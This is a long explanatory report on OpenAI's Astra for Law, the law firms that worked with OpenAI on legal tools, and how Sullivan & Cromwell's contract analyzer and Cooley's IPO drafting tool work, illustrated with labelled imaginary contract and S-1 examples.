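# The law firms that worked with OpenAI on Astra for Law

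## What is Astra for Law, and how was it launched?

Astra for Law is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time, set up for legal research and drafting. OpenAI released it on 17 September 2026 and offered it first to selected law firms. The launch announcement, *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), says it combines GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, with "settings, tools, and context tailored for professional legal work". These additions are a large searchable index of US law and standing instructions on how to analyse a legal problem and write up the answer.

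Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) named five firms that had worked with OpenAI on testing and developing legal AI applications: Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray, Cooley, Latham & Watkins, and Wachtell Lipton. That description covers more than Astra for Law. OpenAI's engineers also built custom tools for some of the five on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, with administrative and data controls. Each custom tool belongs to one firm and draws on that firm's documents and methods, while Astra for Law is a product for many firms. Press coverage often fails to distinguish between building a custom tool, working on Astra for Law, and having early access to it.

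### A configuration of an existing model

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, wrote that Astra for Law is not a new model, and OpenAI's own use of the word "configured" supports this. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, called it a GPT-6 model tailored for legal work, which could suggest that OpenAI had trained something new.

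To train a new model, a developer runs huge amounts of text through a network and adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts the text well. Configuring a model leaves the weights alone and changes what surrounds them, such as the sources the software can search and the instructions it receives before the user's question. Thomson Reuters, which owns both Reuters and the Westlaw research database, had trained a model of its own a month earlier. Because Astra for Law is a configuration of GPT-6 Astra, it reasons as well or as badly as that model does, and comparing it with plain GPT-6 Astra with web search shows roughly how much the legal additions help. Riley reports that when OpenAI ran this comparison on a set of legal research questions, Astra for Law scored 54% and plain GPT-6 Astra with web search scored 38.7%.

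### The parts

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, two weeks before the legal version. OpenAI (2026) states in its training-data summary for the European Union's AI Act that GPT-6 Astra is itself a new model, not a modification or fine-tune (a finished model trained further, usually on narrower material) of an earlier one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing because of the model's hacking abilities. Law was at most a minor part of the debut, though the demonstration video showed Astra formatting a legal contract.

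*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, gives two figures that matter to a lawyer. The maximum input is 922,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 700,000 words, which is enough for a client's contract, the relevant statutes and a thick stack of court opinions at once. The knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training material ends, is 30 April 2026. Courts issue opinions every working day, and any of them can undo an older one, so a model relying only on its training was already twenty weeks behind the law on launch day.

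The legal search index addresses that gap. It holds US court opinions and statutes, agency regulations and rulings, and court procedural rules. Riley puts its size at more than 230 million URLs and reports that OpenAI adds sources daily. Such an index works like a search engine limited to chosen material. The software sends it a query and adds the text of the returned documents to the model's input, where the model can quote and cite it. A citation to one of these documents at least points to something that exists, whereas a model answering from memory can invent a plausible case name. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

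The 230 million figure counts web addresses, not legal authorities. One body of regulations can take up thousands of addresses, and a single opinion may have several, so the figure gives little idea of how fully the index covers, for example, unpublished trial court rulings. All the categories listed are American, so for a question of English or German law the model would have to rely on its memory or the open web.

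The case law comes from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The choice is notable because American lawyers have long done most of their case research in commercial databases such as Westlaw, whose publishers add their own summaries and cross-references to the opinions. Any opinion missing from CourtListener is presumably missing from Astra for Law's index too.

Least is known about the instructions, which Reuters describes only as specialised for legal analysis and writing. Instructions to a language model are usually plain prose that the software places before each user's question. For legal work, they would presumably cover ranking authorities by court and date, tying each proposition to a source, and flagging unsettled law, but that is a guess based on their purpose.

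### One question, from facts to answer

OpenAI's announcement puts legal research under the heading "from facts to a supported answer". The example below uses real statutes and court decisions but an imaginary client. Its steps are inferred from the product's components, not taken from a real session.

A software company in San Diego wants to hire an engineer who will move from Texas to California for the job. The engineer's contract with a Texas employer forbids working for any competitor for a year. The company's lawyer selects Astra for Law in ChatGPT, describes the situation and asks whether the old employer can enforce that restriction.

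The client's story is a poor search query, so the model first has to work out which legal questions it raises. Is a non-compete clause valid under California law? Would a court apply California law at all, given that the parties signed in Texas? Could the old employer sue the San Diego company itself for interfering with the contract? Each question needs its own search.

A good search for authorities on the first question returns section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which voids most contracts that keep a person out of a lawful profession or trade. It also returns section 16600.5, which has extended the rule to contracts signed outside the state since 2024, and *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, a 2008 California Supreme Court decision. It will probably also return some older decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read section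 16600 to permit narrow restraints.

*Edwards* deals with two disputes, one about a non-compete clause and one about a release of legal claims. Only the first is relevant here, so the model has to find the paragraphs in which the court rules on the non-compete clause. This is a different skill from finding the right opinion, and the benchmark OpenAI chose for the launch rewards both, as Riley notes.

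The model has to judge which decisions are binding. The California Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of a California statute, so *Edwards* binds every lower court in the state. The older Ninth Circuit decisions do not, and the court in *Edwards* expressly declined to follow their reading. A search that ranks documents by similarity may well still put them near the top, because they discuss the same section in much the same words as the lawyer's question. Texas law enforces reasonable non-competes, and a Texas judge may see no reason to apply California's rule. The model also has to look for later cases. If a California appeals court had ruled on section 16600.5 in July 2026, the decision would not be in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and the model could find it only through the index.

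The answer should be a short memorandum telling the lawyer that a California court would very probably refuse to enforce the clause, and that the main danger is the old employer suing first in Texas. It should also tell the lawyer to check whether the contract specifies which state's law governs it, because the client didn't mention this. Each statement of law has a citation that the lawyer can open and read.

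Of these steps, deciding which authorities are binding seems to be the one where an error would be hardest to spot. An index does much to prevent invented cases, but it does much less to prevent the model from misjudging a real case, where the citation and quotation are accurate but the conclusion is wrong. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written ten days before the legal version appeared, conceded that the underlying model might already be very useful if an experienced lawyer supervised it, a condition that still applies with the index.

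### The run-up

For years OpenAI had reached lawyers mostly through companies that built legal software on its models. One of them was Ironclad, which sells contract management software and had OpenAI as a customer. Practice Source's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* describes Ironclad as among the first legal vendors to use large language models at scale, using OpenAI's models for contract review and redlining (marking up a draft with proposed changes).

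In the spring of 2026, OpenAI began to approach the legal market directly. On 18 May, Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Plans 'Codex For Legal'* (2026) reported on a planned legal edition of Codex. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. The article raised the question of whether law firms would need expert engineers to use the legal edition. On 2 June, OpenAI released Codex plugins for public equity investment, banking and sales, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026) reported that legal features would follow soon.

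Around the same time, OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, Ironclad's co-founder and former chief executive, to lead its legal products. Boehmig had practised as a corporate lawyer before starting Ironclad, which sold software to lawyers, in 2014. Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI* discussed the appointment alongside a release by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had released more than 20 connectors to legal software and 12 plugins for specific practice areas.

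The September launch included much more than a set of Codex plugins. Lawyers can select Astra for Law from a menu without technical help, but the custom firm tools required OpenAI engineers to work inside individual firms.

### The launch terms

Selected firms got Astra for Law through the Trusted Access Program, which added protections for confidential client work. Their lawyers could use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, where Riley reports that it appeared in the model picker as "GPT-6 Astra Law". Access was limited to these firms for two months. On 17 November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced an updated version, which every ChatGPT Enterprise customer could request access to.

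Even the ordinary GPT-6 Astra was off by default for law firms using ChatGPT Enterprise, though their administrators could turn it on, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers from the week after the model's release. Administrators could also limit the model to approved websites and desktop applications, and control uploads and downloads.

Software companies had to wait longer. They use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their programs send requests to a model and receive its output. A lawyer who uses Harvey or Legora, two companies that sell AI tools to law firms, may never open ChatGPT, because the vendor's software sends the requests. OpenAI named both companies as customers that would be able to build on Astra for Law, but the API version, gpt-6-astra-law, had no release date or price at launch. For comparison, plain GPT-6 Astra started at $10 per million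 input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, a request with the maximum input would cost at least $9.22, not counting the output.

OpenAI also announced 26 plugins from legal technology companies on the same day. A plugin connects ChatGPT to another company's software, so a user can search or update records there without leaving the conversation. The announcement named only four of the vendors: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. Ambrogi asked OpenAI for the full list but got no answer, and he identified twelve more from what vendors sent him. If all twelve are among the 26, ten remain unidentified. Everlaw's plugin gives access to the evidence in a case, Ironclad's searches a company's contracts, and Laurel's retrieves lawyers' time entries. CourtListener also has a plugin, separate from its place in the index.

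Lawyers and legal engineers outside those companies contributed another nine plugins. Together, the nine plugins included 47 custom skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. ChatGPT for Word, which brings the assistant into the program where lawyers do much of their drafting, also became generally available that day.

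## Which law firms worked with OpenAI, and what was their part?

At the launch, OpenAI named five firms it had worked with. Its engineers built custom tools for three of them. Latham & Watkins worked on how to handle confidential information, and Wachtell Lipton explored whether AI could help with advice that depends on a lawyer's judgment.

| Firm | Kind of work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Custom tool | Review of new agreements against the firm's playbooks (its written guides to the terms it seeks, accepts or refuses) and selected earlier contracts |
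| Ropes & Gray | Custom tool | Due diligence, the review of a company's contracts and records before a deal |
| Cooley | Custom tool | A firm-specific tool on ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Latham & Watkins | Governance design | Information permissions, client instructions and ethical walls, which keep lawyers out of files they must not see |
| Wachtell Lipton | Exploratory work | AI support for sophisticated legal judgment |

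Riley describes Latham's work in the present tense, so it was apparently still going on at launch, when Sullivan & Cromwell already had a tool. Reuters makes clear that the list of five firms comes from OpenAI, so it covers the relationships OpenAI chose to publicise, and presumably only firms that agreed to the publicity.

### Wachtell Lipton's project

Wachtell is much smaller than the other four firms and works mainly from one office in New York. It is best known for advising company boards on takeovers, and one of its founders, Martin Lipton, devised the "poison pill" defence against hostile bids in the 1980s. The firm is also OpenAI's longtime outside counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026).

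The stated subject of its work with OpenAI, support for sophisticated legal judgment, is harder to define than contract review. Suppose a company's directors receive an unwanted offer at 30% above the market price and ask their lawyers whether they can refuse it. Under the case law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors who resist a bid must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded proportionately. A research tool can find those cases, but the lawyers still have to estimate how a particular judge will view the directors' motives, whether the bidder will raise its price and how long the shareholders will wait. Two experienced lawyers could disagree about all of this, and the outcome might not show who had the better argument.

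That makes such a tool hard to test. If software misses a clause during due diligence, a second lawyer can find it in the contract. Advice to a board has no single correct answer to check against, so Wachtell and OpenAI would have to rely on the opinions of senior lawyers, who are expensive and few. "Support" could also mean fairly modest help, such as finding comparable past bids or arguing against a draft opinion before the client sees it. Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*, reports that Astra for Law itself can develop arguments and identify strong counterarguments. Wachtell's project may therefore overlap with the general product more than the contract and diligence tools do.

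OpenAI and Wachtell appear to have disclosed little about their project beyond its subject. They have not announced a finished tool, and it is unclear which model the lawyers used, how many took part or what they concluded. The project could be a series of conversations or a working prototype.

### How OpenAI's engineers built the custom tools

Riley reports that OpenAI placed engineers inside individual firms to build these tools. People in this role are usually called forward-deployed engineers, a title that the data analysis company Palantir made common. They work alongside a customer's staff and build software around that customer's data and working methods, rather than building one product for many customers.

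Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Launches ‘Deployment Company’* quotes OpenAI's description of its general method. The engineers first look for where AI could be most useful to the customer, and the customer's leaders help choose a few pieces of work to start with. The engineers then design, build and test the software inside the organisation, and connect OpenAI's models to its data, existing tools and controls. This description covers customers of every kind, so a law firm may have followed a different sequence.

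For the law firms, the work had four main parts: a custom interface, connections to the firm's own data, limits on the sources the tool could use, and steps at which a lawyer reviews the output. For example, a property law firm might want a tool that reviews commercial leases.

In ordinary ChatGPT, a lawyer has to explain the task each time. A custom interface could instead offer a short form where the lawyer uploads a lease and marks whether the client is the landlord or the tenant. The software would then turn those choices into detailed instructions for the model, so that a first-year lawyer and a partner get the same kind of review.

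The connection to the firm's data lets the tool fetch earlier leases from the firm's document system. Most firms have thousands of these, and many are poor examples to follow. The firm may have accepted a bad repair clause in one lease because the client was desperate to sign. If the tool searched everything, it could find that clause and recommend it as the firm's normal position. So the engineers restrict the tool to permitted sources, perhaps forty leases picked by the firm's property partners.

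Finally, the tool could show each suggested change beside the earlier lease that supports it, and require a lawyer to accept or reject the change before the draft leaves the firm. This review catches errors only if the lawyer reads both passages, and a lawyer who has accepted the last fifty suggestions may well stop reading them.

The engineers can write the software, but they can't tell a good lease from a bad one. The firm's lawyers have to choose the model documents and explain the reasons behind them, which often only a partner remembers. They would probably also test the tool on completed deals, where they know what a careful review should find. Because this work is slow and lawyers normally bill by the hour, it may make up most of the cost.

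None of these steps requires retraining the model, so a custom tool is a configuration in the same sense that Astra for Law is.

Riley identifies the platform as ChatGPT Enterprise but does not name the model behind the Sullivan & Cromwell or Ropes & Gray tool. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two weeks before it announced the tools, which is very little time to build and test software for confidential deals. Unless the firms had the model before its release, the engineers probably did much of the work on an earlier one. They could later switch a finished tool to GPT-6 Astra without rebuilding the interface or the data connections, but they would need to repeat their tests because a new model can handle the same instructions differently. The tools may therefore have changed models between the summer and the launch.

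### The OpenAI Deployment Company

In May 2026, OpenAI set up a separate business for this kind of engineering, the OpenAI Deployment Company. Cooley, one of the five firms, advised OpenAI on forming it. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026) describes it as a partnership between OpenAI and 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators (companies that connect software from different makers). The partners include Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and McKinsey. ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch* puts the investment at £4 billion.

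The company's first acquisition was the consultancy Tomoro, which was to add about 150 engineers and other deployment staff. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, which would bring its total to hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Axios saw this as part of a wider move by AI companies into work that consulting firms used to do.

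By September OpenAI's engineers were working inside law firms, but it is uncertain whether the Deployment Company employed them or built the firms' tools. OpenAI states that the Deployment Company supplies the forward-deployed engineers for its Enterprise Frontier Program, a service for large organisations. However, Riley calls the people inside the law firms OpenAI engineers, and OpenAI had forward-deployed engineers before it created the Deployment Company. Artificial Lawyer noted in May that OpenAI had not mentioned law when it announced the venture, though the publication thought the largest law firms were potential customers. It added that about two dozen much smaller consultancies already offered law firms similar help.

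### Willkie's collaboration

Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a New York firm with about 1,300 lawyers in 16 offices, also worked with OpenAI but did most of the building itself. It announced the collaboration on 22 July 2026, eight weeks before Astra for Law launched, and is not among the five firms in Reuters' report.

Willkie planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise to the whole firm and to use OpenAI's latest models in its own software (Willkie, 2026). The firm already had an internal AI organisation, Willkie Works, with its own engineers and a family of products called Wendell. One product gives lawyers one place to access the firm's AI tools, and another trains lawyers. Others deal with the firm's finances, class action claimants and secondaries, which are sales of existing stakes in private investment funds. Willkie also expected its engineers to use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to design and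 test new software.

Willkie differs from Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Cooley mainly in that its own engineers build the software, while OpenAI provides models, "technical resources" and enterprise features. OpenAI's engineers came into the other three firms and built tools with the lawyers. "Technical resources" could include some time from OpenAI's engineers, but Willkie does not mention any working inside the firm. Jason Boehmig, OpenAI's head of legal products, praised the arrangement for giving Willkie's lawyers and technologists "the power of coding".

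A firm that builds its own tool needs to hire and keep good engineers, which few law firms have had to do. A firm that relies on OpenAI's engineers may struggle to maintain the tool after they leave, and it becomes more dependent on one supplier. Willkie seems to have wanted to avoid that dependence, since it also works with Harvey and uses Protégé, an AI assistant from the legal publisher LexisNexis. In May, Artificial Lawyer called the law firm Freshfields' deal with Anthropic "all-in" and asked whether another firm might make the same commitment to OpenAI, but Willkie's arrangement falls well short of that.

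Most of Willkie's announcement is about future work. The firm's Wendell products existed before the collaboration, and it wrote that OpenAI's models "will help power" the next versions. The announcement is good evidence of how Willkie intended to work with OpenAI, but it does not show that any particular tool had changed by July.

### Were the firms "co-developing" Astra for Law?

If the five firms co-developed Astra for Law, they must have helped decide what went into it, perhaps by choosing sources for the legal index or writing some of the instructions on legal analysis. Building a tool for a firm's own lawyers is different from co-developing Astra for Law, even when OpenAI's engineers do both at the same time and announce them on the same day.

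Reuters reported that OpenAI had worked with firms including the five "on testing and developing legal AI applications". Earlier in the same article, Reuters wrote that Astra for Law would help firms and software providers to "build custom applications for lawyers", which suggests that the applications are separate from Astra for Law. The phrase "testing and developing" also does not show which firms did which. It could describe a firm whose lawyers spent a month trying out research questions or one that had had an engineer in its office since spring.

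Legal Business, a British trade magazine, describes the firms' part more loosely. The line under the headline of *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026) lists Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham and Ropes "among firms working with AI company to develop legal tech". "Legal tech" can mean almost any software that lawyers use. Lewallen does not say that the three firms were developing Astra for Law, though a reader could easily conclude this because the line sits directly under a headline about that product.

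OpenAI's presentation makes the confusion understandable. OpenAI called Astra for Law a "foundation" on which law firms and software companies could build, so the firms' contribution would be built on top of the product. The same announcement has a separate section headed "Build ChatGPT around your firm’s expertise". But OpenAI's short summary of the page uses the broader name "OpenAI for Law" and lists "custom firm workflows" next to the AI model and the data controls. Taylor went further, writing that firms could build Astra for Law around their own precedents and methods, then immediately mentioning the custom applications that OpenAI had already developed. According to Riley, those tools ran on ChatGPT Enterprise.

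OpenAI had used stronger language about a customer a week earlier. On 10 September it launched a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, reported under a headline that described the product as "developed with Morgan Stanley". In *Introducing ChatGPT financial services*, OpenAI said that a collaboration had shaped the product itself by showing the company which problems to solve and that it had "guided us on the solutions". Reuters' report on the legal launch contains no comparable claim about a law firm, although OpenAI would have had good reason to advertise such help from such prestigious firms. This is only weak evidence, because the difference could come from the habits of two marketing teams.

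Of the firms, Latham seems the most likely to have influenced the shared product. Every large firm needs ethical walls and has clients who restrict the use of their documents, whereas a tool tailored to Sullivan & Cromwell's negotiating positions is of no use to Cooley. If Latham and OpenAI find a good way to enforce those restrictions in ChatGPT, OpenAI will have a strong reason to offer it to other firms. Riley mentions Latham's work directly after the data protections for eligible firms, which fits this reading. It is unclear whether any of Latham's ideas had reached the product by September.

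The testing probably had some effect too. Lawyers who try a research tool complain about bad answers, and OpenAI could have changed the instructions or added sources in response, but Reuters gives no example of such a change. The evidence is therefore too weak to call the firms' work on Astra for Law "co-developing." The word is fair for the custom tools at Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Cooley, if their lawyers did the work that forward-deployed engineering normally requires of them.

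### Who had early access?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of the firms that received Astra for Law first. Reuters and Riley refer only to "selected" firms, and Lewallen's headline refers to "select firms". Taylor writes that the product was available only in the United States at first, with other countries expected to follow.

Reuters names five firms that worked with OpenAI on legal applications, and refers separately to the first users of Astra for Law. Most or all of the five probably had access to the new product, but they did not need it to work with OpenAI, because the custom tools ran on ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm could also have joined the Trusted Access Program without any earlier project with OpenAI.

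OpenAI had other partners in the legal world besides the five. Reuters' word "including" allows for others, and Willkie was one. Legal IT Insider's *Willkie Farr partners with OpenAI to develop proprietary AI platforms and solutions* also names Dentons, one of the world's largest law firms, whose work with OpenAI the publication had covered in December 2025. Companies' internal legal teams formed similar partnerships. According to Law360 Pulse's *AT&T Partners With OpenAI For Legal Dept. Revamp*, AT&T's lawyers are working with OpenAI to build "the AI-enabled in-house legal department of the future". Any of these organisations might have been among the first to try Astra for Law, but their partnerships do not establish that they were.

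## What do the Sullivan & Cromwell and Cooley tools do?

Sullivan & Cromwell's tool reviews contracts, and Cooley's helps a company write the document it must file before selling shares to the public. Both tools address the same problem with long legal documents, which is that a sentence on page 9 can change the effect of a sentence on page 70, and the person who edits one may never reread the other.

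### Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyzer

Sullivan & Cromwell is a New York firm best known for handling large mergers and representing banks. When the other side in a deal sends a draft agreement, the firm's lawyers have to work out which terms are normal, which could hurt the client and what to ask for instead. The agreement analyzer does a first pass of that work. It compares the draft with the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedent agreements, and looks for risks, including those that are apparent only when several provisions are read together. It then proposes redlines and drafts advice for the client, which the firm's lawyers are supposed to challenge before anyone relies on it.

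Riley says the software uses the playbooks and precedents to review a new deal, then presents its findings as proposed redlines. The steps in between are less clear, but most of them follow from the task.

A playbook contains rules. For example, it might set the preferred limit on a supplier's liability at one year's fees and the fallback at two years' fees, with an instruction to ask a partner about anything higher. A precedent agreement is an earlier contract that lawyers use as a model, not a court ruling. Both sides of a real deal were willing to sign its wording. The tool can use the playbook to decide whether a term is acceptable and the precedents to write a replacement.

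The sources will sometimes conflict. If a playbook prohibits unlimited indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) but three of five selected precedents contain one, the tool would do better to show the lawyer the conflict than to resolve it.

Long before large language models, contract-review software labelled each passage by type, such as an indemnity or a termination right, and compared it with approved wording. This method finds missing and unusual clauses, but it is much less useful when every clause looks normal and the danger comes from how the clauses combine.

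There are also many possible combinations of clauses. A contract with 120 clauses contains 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three, and nobody checks them all. An experienced lawyer instead follows the links that the drafters left, such as defined terms, cross-references and phrases like "except as provided in section 14". A language model can follow the same links if the whole contract is in its input. But it can still fail to connect two passages in that input, especially if nothing in the wording of one points to the other.

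### A $10 million limit that fails

An imaginary contract illustrates the problem. The firm's client sells warehouse software to a retailer for $5 million a year, and the retailer's lawyers have sent a draft with these four provisions:

- Section 1 defines "Losses" as all losses, costs and damages, including lost profits, whether or not they arise from a third party's claim.
- Section 12.1 limits each side's total liability to $10 million, except under section 14.
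- Section 12.2 excludes liability for lost profits, except under section 14.
- Section 14 requires the supplier to indemnify the retailer against all Losses that result from a breach of the agreement.

Suppose the playbook accepts a limit of up to two years' fees. Section 12.1 passes because its limit is exactly two years' fees. Section 12.2 favours the supplier. The playbook also accepts an unlimited indemnity for claims by outsiders, such as a patent owner who sues the retailer for using the software. A hurried reviewer could easily mistake section 14 for that kind of indemnity, because the definition of "Losses" that includes the retailer's lost profits is perhaps forty pages earlier. The playbook may also have no rule about definitions.

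Suppose the software fails for nine days in December. The retailer loses $24 million in profits, spends $5 million on temporary staff and trucks, and pays $2 million to settle claims by merchants who sell through its website. A lawyer who had read only section 12 would expect the supplier to owe $7 million, because section 12.2 excludes the lost profits. The lawyer would also tell the client that no failure could cost more than $10 million.

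Both statements are wrong. The failure is a breach of the agreement, so section 14 applies to all the retailer's Losses. Neither the limit nor the exclusion applies to section 14. The supplier owes $31 million, more than six years' fees. The limit protects the supplier from almost nothing, because nearly any claim the retailer might bring would be for a breach.

To find this, the tool has to follow "Losses" from section 14 back to section 1, and the exceptions in section 12 forward to section 14. It also has to treat "a breach of the agreement" as covering ordinary failures as well as serious ones.

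The governing law matters too. In *Hooper Associates v. AGS Computers* (1989), New York's highest court refused to apply an indemnity to legal fees from a lawsuit between the two parties to the contract, because the contract did not make that intention unmistakably clear. The definition in the example explicitly covers Losses that do not arise from a third party's claim. Without those words, a supplier in New York could argue that section 14 covers only the $2 million paid to the merchants. A tool that looked only at the contract might report the same $31 million exposure with or without those words, and a lawyer who knew the case would correct it.

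### The redlines and the draft advice

The simplest redline would narrow "Losses" to sums the retailer must pay to third parties. Section 14 would then cover the $2 million for the merchants. The $5 million for staff and trucks would fall under the ordinary $10 million limit, and section 12.2 would exclude the lost profits. The supplier's bill would return to $7 million. If the firm has negotiated this change before, it can take tested wording from a precedent agreement.

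The retailer may refuse, so the tool might suggest a compromise in which the supplier's liability under section 14 "shall not exceed $20 million". That wording would limit only what the retailer can recover under section 14. The retailer could still claim $20 million of its lost profits under that section and the other $7 million as ordinary damages under section 12, for a total of $27 million. To hold the total at $20 million, the new sentence would have to apply a single limit to payments under both sections combined.

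So a proposed redline can create the same kind of problem the tool is meant to find. A careful lawyer would rerun the analysis on the revised draft, and again after each round of negotiation, because the retailer's lawyers will be changing other clauses.

The draft advice is for a different reader. The supplier's chief executive needs to know, without going through the section numbers, that the contract could cost the company $31 million instead of the $10 million it expects, that changing one definition would fix this, and how hard the company should push for the change. A model can write the first two parts from the contract. The third depends on facts that are probably in none of the documents, such as whether the supplier's insurance would pay, how badly it needs this customer and whether the retailer has another supplier waiting.

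That is a good reason for lawyers to challenge the advice and not just proofread it. They need to ask whether the tool has misread an exception, whether the bad outcome is likely enough to justify using bargaining power to prevent it, and whether the tool has missed anything. Omissions are the hardest to check because when the tool does not flag a clause, the lawyer cannot tell from the output whether the clause is safe or the tool overlooked a problem.

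Too many warnings would be a problem as well. If the analyzer reported sixty risky combinations in a contract and only four mattered, a lawyer would have to read all sixty to find the four. A tired associate might instead send most of the redlines to the other side, whose lawyers would conclude that the client was difficult and resist every change. A good analyzer therefore has to rank its findings, which requires knowing what clients fight over, and the playbooks may cover that only partly.

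### Users and results at Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for its AI practice, carries the headline "Sullivan & Cromwell Announces Custom Tool Built in Collaboration with OpenAI". It also lists a Bloomberg Law article, under the date 1 October 2026, in which partner John Savva discussed the collaboration. The word "Built" suggests that at least one version was finished, and Riley also writes of the analyzer as something the firm already has.

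Even a finished version of the analyzer could have very few users. Riley does not say how many lawyers use it, how far the rollout has gone, how often it makes mistakes or how much time it saves. It is also unclear whether the whole firm can use it or only a few deal teams, whether it has reviewed agreements in live deals, and which kinds of agreement it can handle. The kind of agreement matters because playbooks are written for particular kinds. Rules for a software licence are little help with a merger agreement, where the dangerous combinations involve different terms, such as the buyer's right to walk away and the fee it must pay if it does.

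The firm and OpenAI have built review by lawyers into the process as a check. It is unclear whether the software also checks its own work, for example by confirming that every clause it cites exists in the draft. Sullivan & Cromwell has an obvious reason to want more than one check, because its court filing in April 2026 contained errors.

Astra for Law's score on legal research questions is weak evidence of how well the analyzer works, because finding the right court opinion is a different task from noticing that a definition defeats a liability limit. A more relevant test would use completed contracts in which senior lawyers had already marked the dangerous combinations of clauses. The firm could count how many of these the tool found, how many false warnings it gave, and how many of its redlines a partner would have sent without changes. The firm would also need to compare the results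 with those of an associate working without the tool, since associates miss things too.

### Cooley's GO Public

Cooley represents many technology and life sciences companies, often from their first investment until they list on a stock exchange. Its custom tool for the listing, GO Public, helps draft the main filing, flags risks for the company's management, and updates the document throughout when the deal changes.

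An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. American law requires the company to register the offering beforehand with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Most American companies do this on Form S-1, which Cooley (2025) called "the primary legal document for executing an IPO". The company also has to apply to an exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, and file a much shorter form to register the shares for trading, but only the S-1 takes months.

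Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, the document investors receive. It describes the business, the risks of investing, the company's plans for the money, its managers and their pay, and its largest shareholders. It also includes audited financial statements. The filing often exceeds 200 pages. Executives, auditors, bankers, and lawyers for both the company and the bankers work on it, and each group knows some parts much better than others. SEC staff then send written comments, and the company files amended versions until the SEC declares the registration effective. The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

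Mistakes in a registration statement can be expensive, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the statement was false or misleading on an important point when it took effect. The company has very few defences, even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the investment banks that sell the shares can usually escape liability only by showing that they investigated carefully, or reasonably relied on an expert such as the auditor.

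Much of the material for a first draft is already in the company's accounts, board minutes, contracts and presentations to earlier investors. The S-1 has a fixed list of topics, so a language model can sort this material into the right sections and write readable text. It probably needs the most supervision on risk factors. A model can easily write the same warnings about intense competition and losing key staff that thousands of companies have used, but the SEC's rules have long discouraged risks that could apply to any company. A useful draft would explain, for example, that this company buys a critical part from one factory, and what would happen if the factory closed.

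Flagging risks for management is different from writing risk factors for investors. Suppose the marketing team describes a "broad customer base" in the business section, while the accountants' note to the financial statements shows that one customer provides 34% of revenue. A tool that compares the two passages can flag the contradiction, but only management knows whether that customer plans to renew its contract, and the lawyers need that answer before they can fix the description.

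GO Public is easy to confuse with IPO GO, a website that Cooley launched in February 2025, long before OpenAI announced its legal product. IPO GO is for executives, legal teams and finance staff who are preparing for an IPO. It has an interactive guide to drafting Form S-1 and resources such as a report on how newly public companies govern themselves. People use IPO GO to learn about the form, whereas GO Public works on a particular company's filing. The guide would be a natural source of instructions for GO Public, but it is unclear whether Cooley used it that way.

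### How one changed price spreads through a filing

An imaginary battery company has 40 million shares and plans to sell 10 million new ones. Its draft S-1 assumes a price of $16 a share, but after talking to investors, the bankers advise $14.

The banks keep 7% of the money raised, and the offering's other costs are $3.8 million. The company has $30 million in cash and will use the proceeds to repay a $50 million loan and build a $60 million factory within the year. Its other operations lose $5 million a month. Before the offering, its net tangible book value (its physical and financial assets minus its debts) is $20 million. The new price changes at least six numbers.

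| Part of the filing | Figure | At $16 | At $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover page | Total raised | $160.0 million | $140.0 million |
| Use of proceeds | Money received after fees and costs | $145.0 million | $126.4 million |
| Use of proceeds | Left after the loan and factory | $35.0 million | $16.4 million |
| Capitalisation | Cash after the offering and loan repayment | $125.0 million | $106.4 million |
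| Dilution | Gap between the price and book value per share | $12.70 | $11.07 |
| Liquidity | How long the cash will last | 13 months | About 9 months |

Calculating the dilution takes two steps, first finding the book value per share after the offering and then subtracting it from the offering price. At $16, the offering raises the book value to $165 million, or $3.30 for each of the 50 million shares, so a new investor pays $12.70 more than the book value per share. At $14, the book value per share is $2.93 and the dilution is $11.07.

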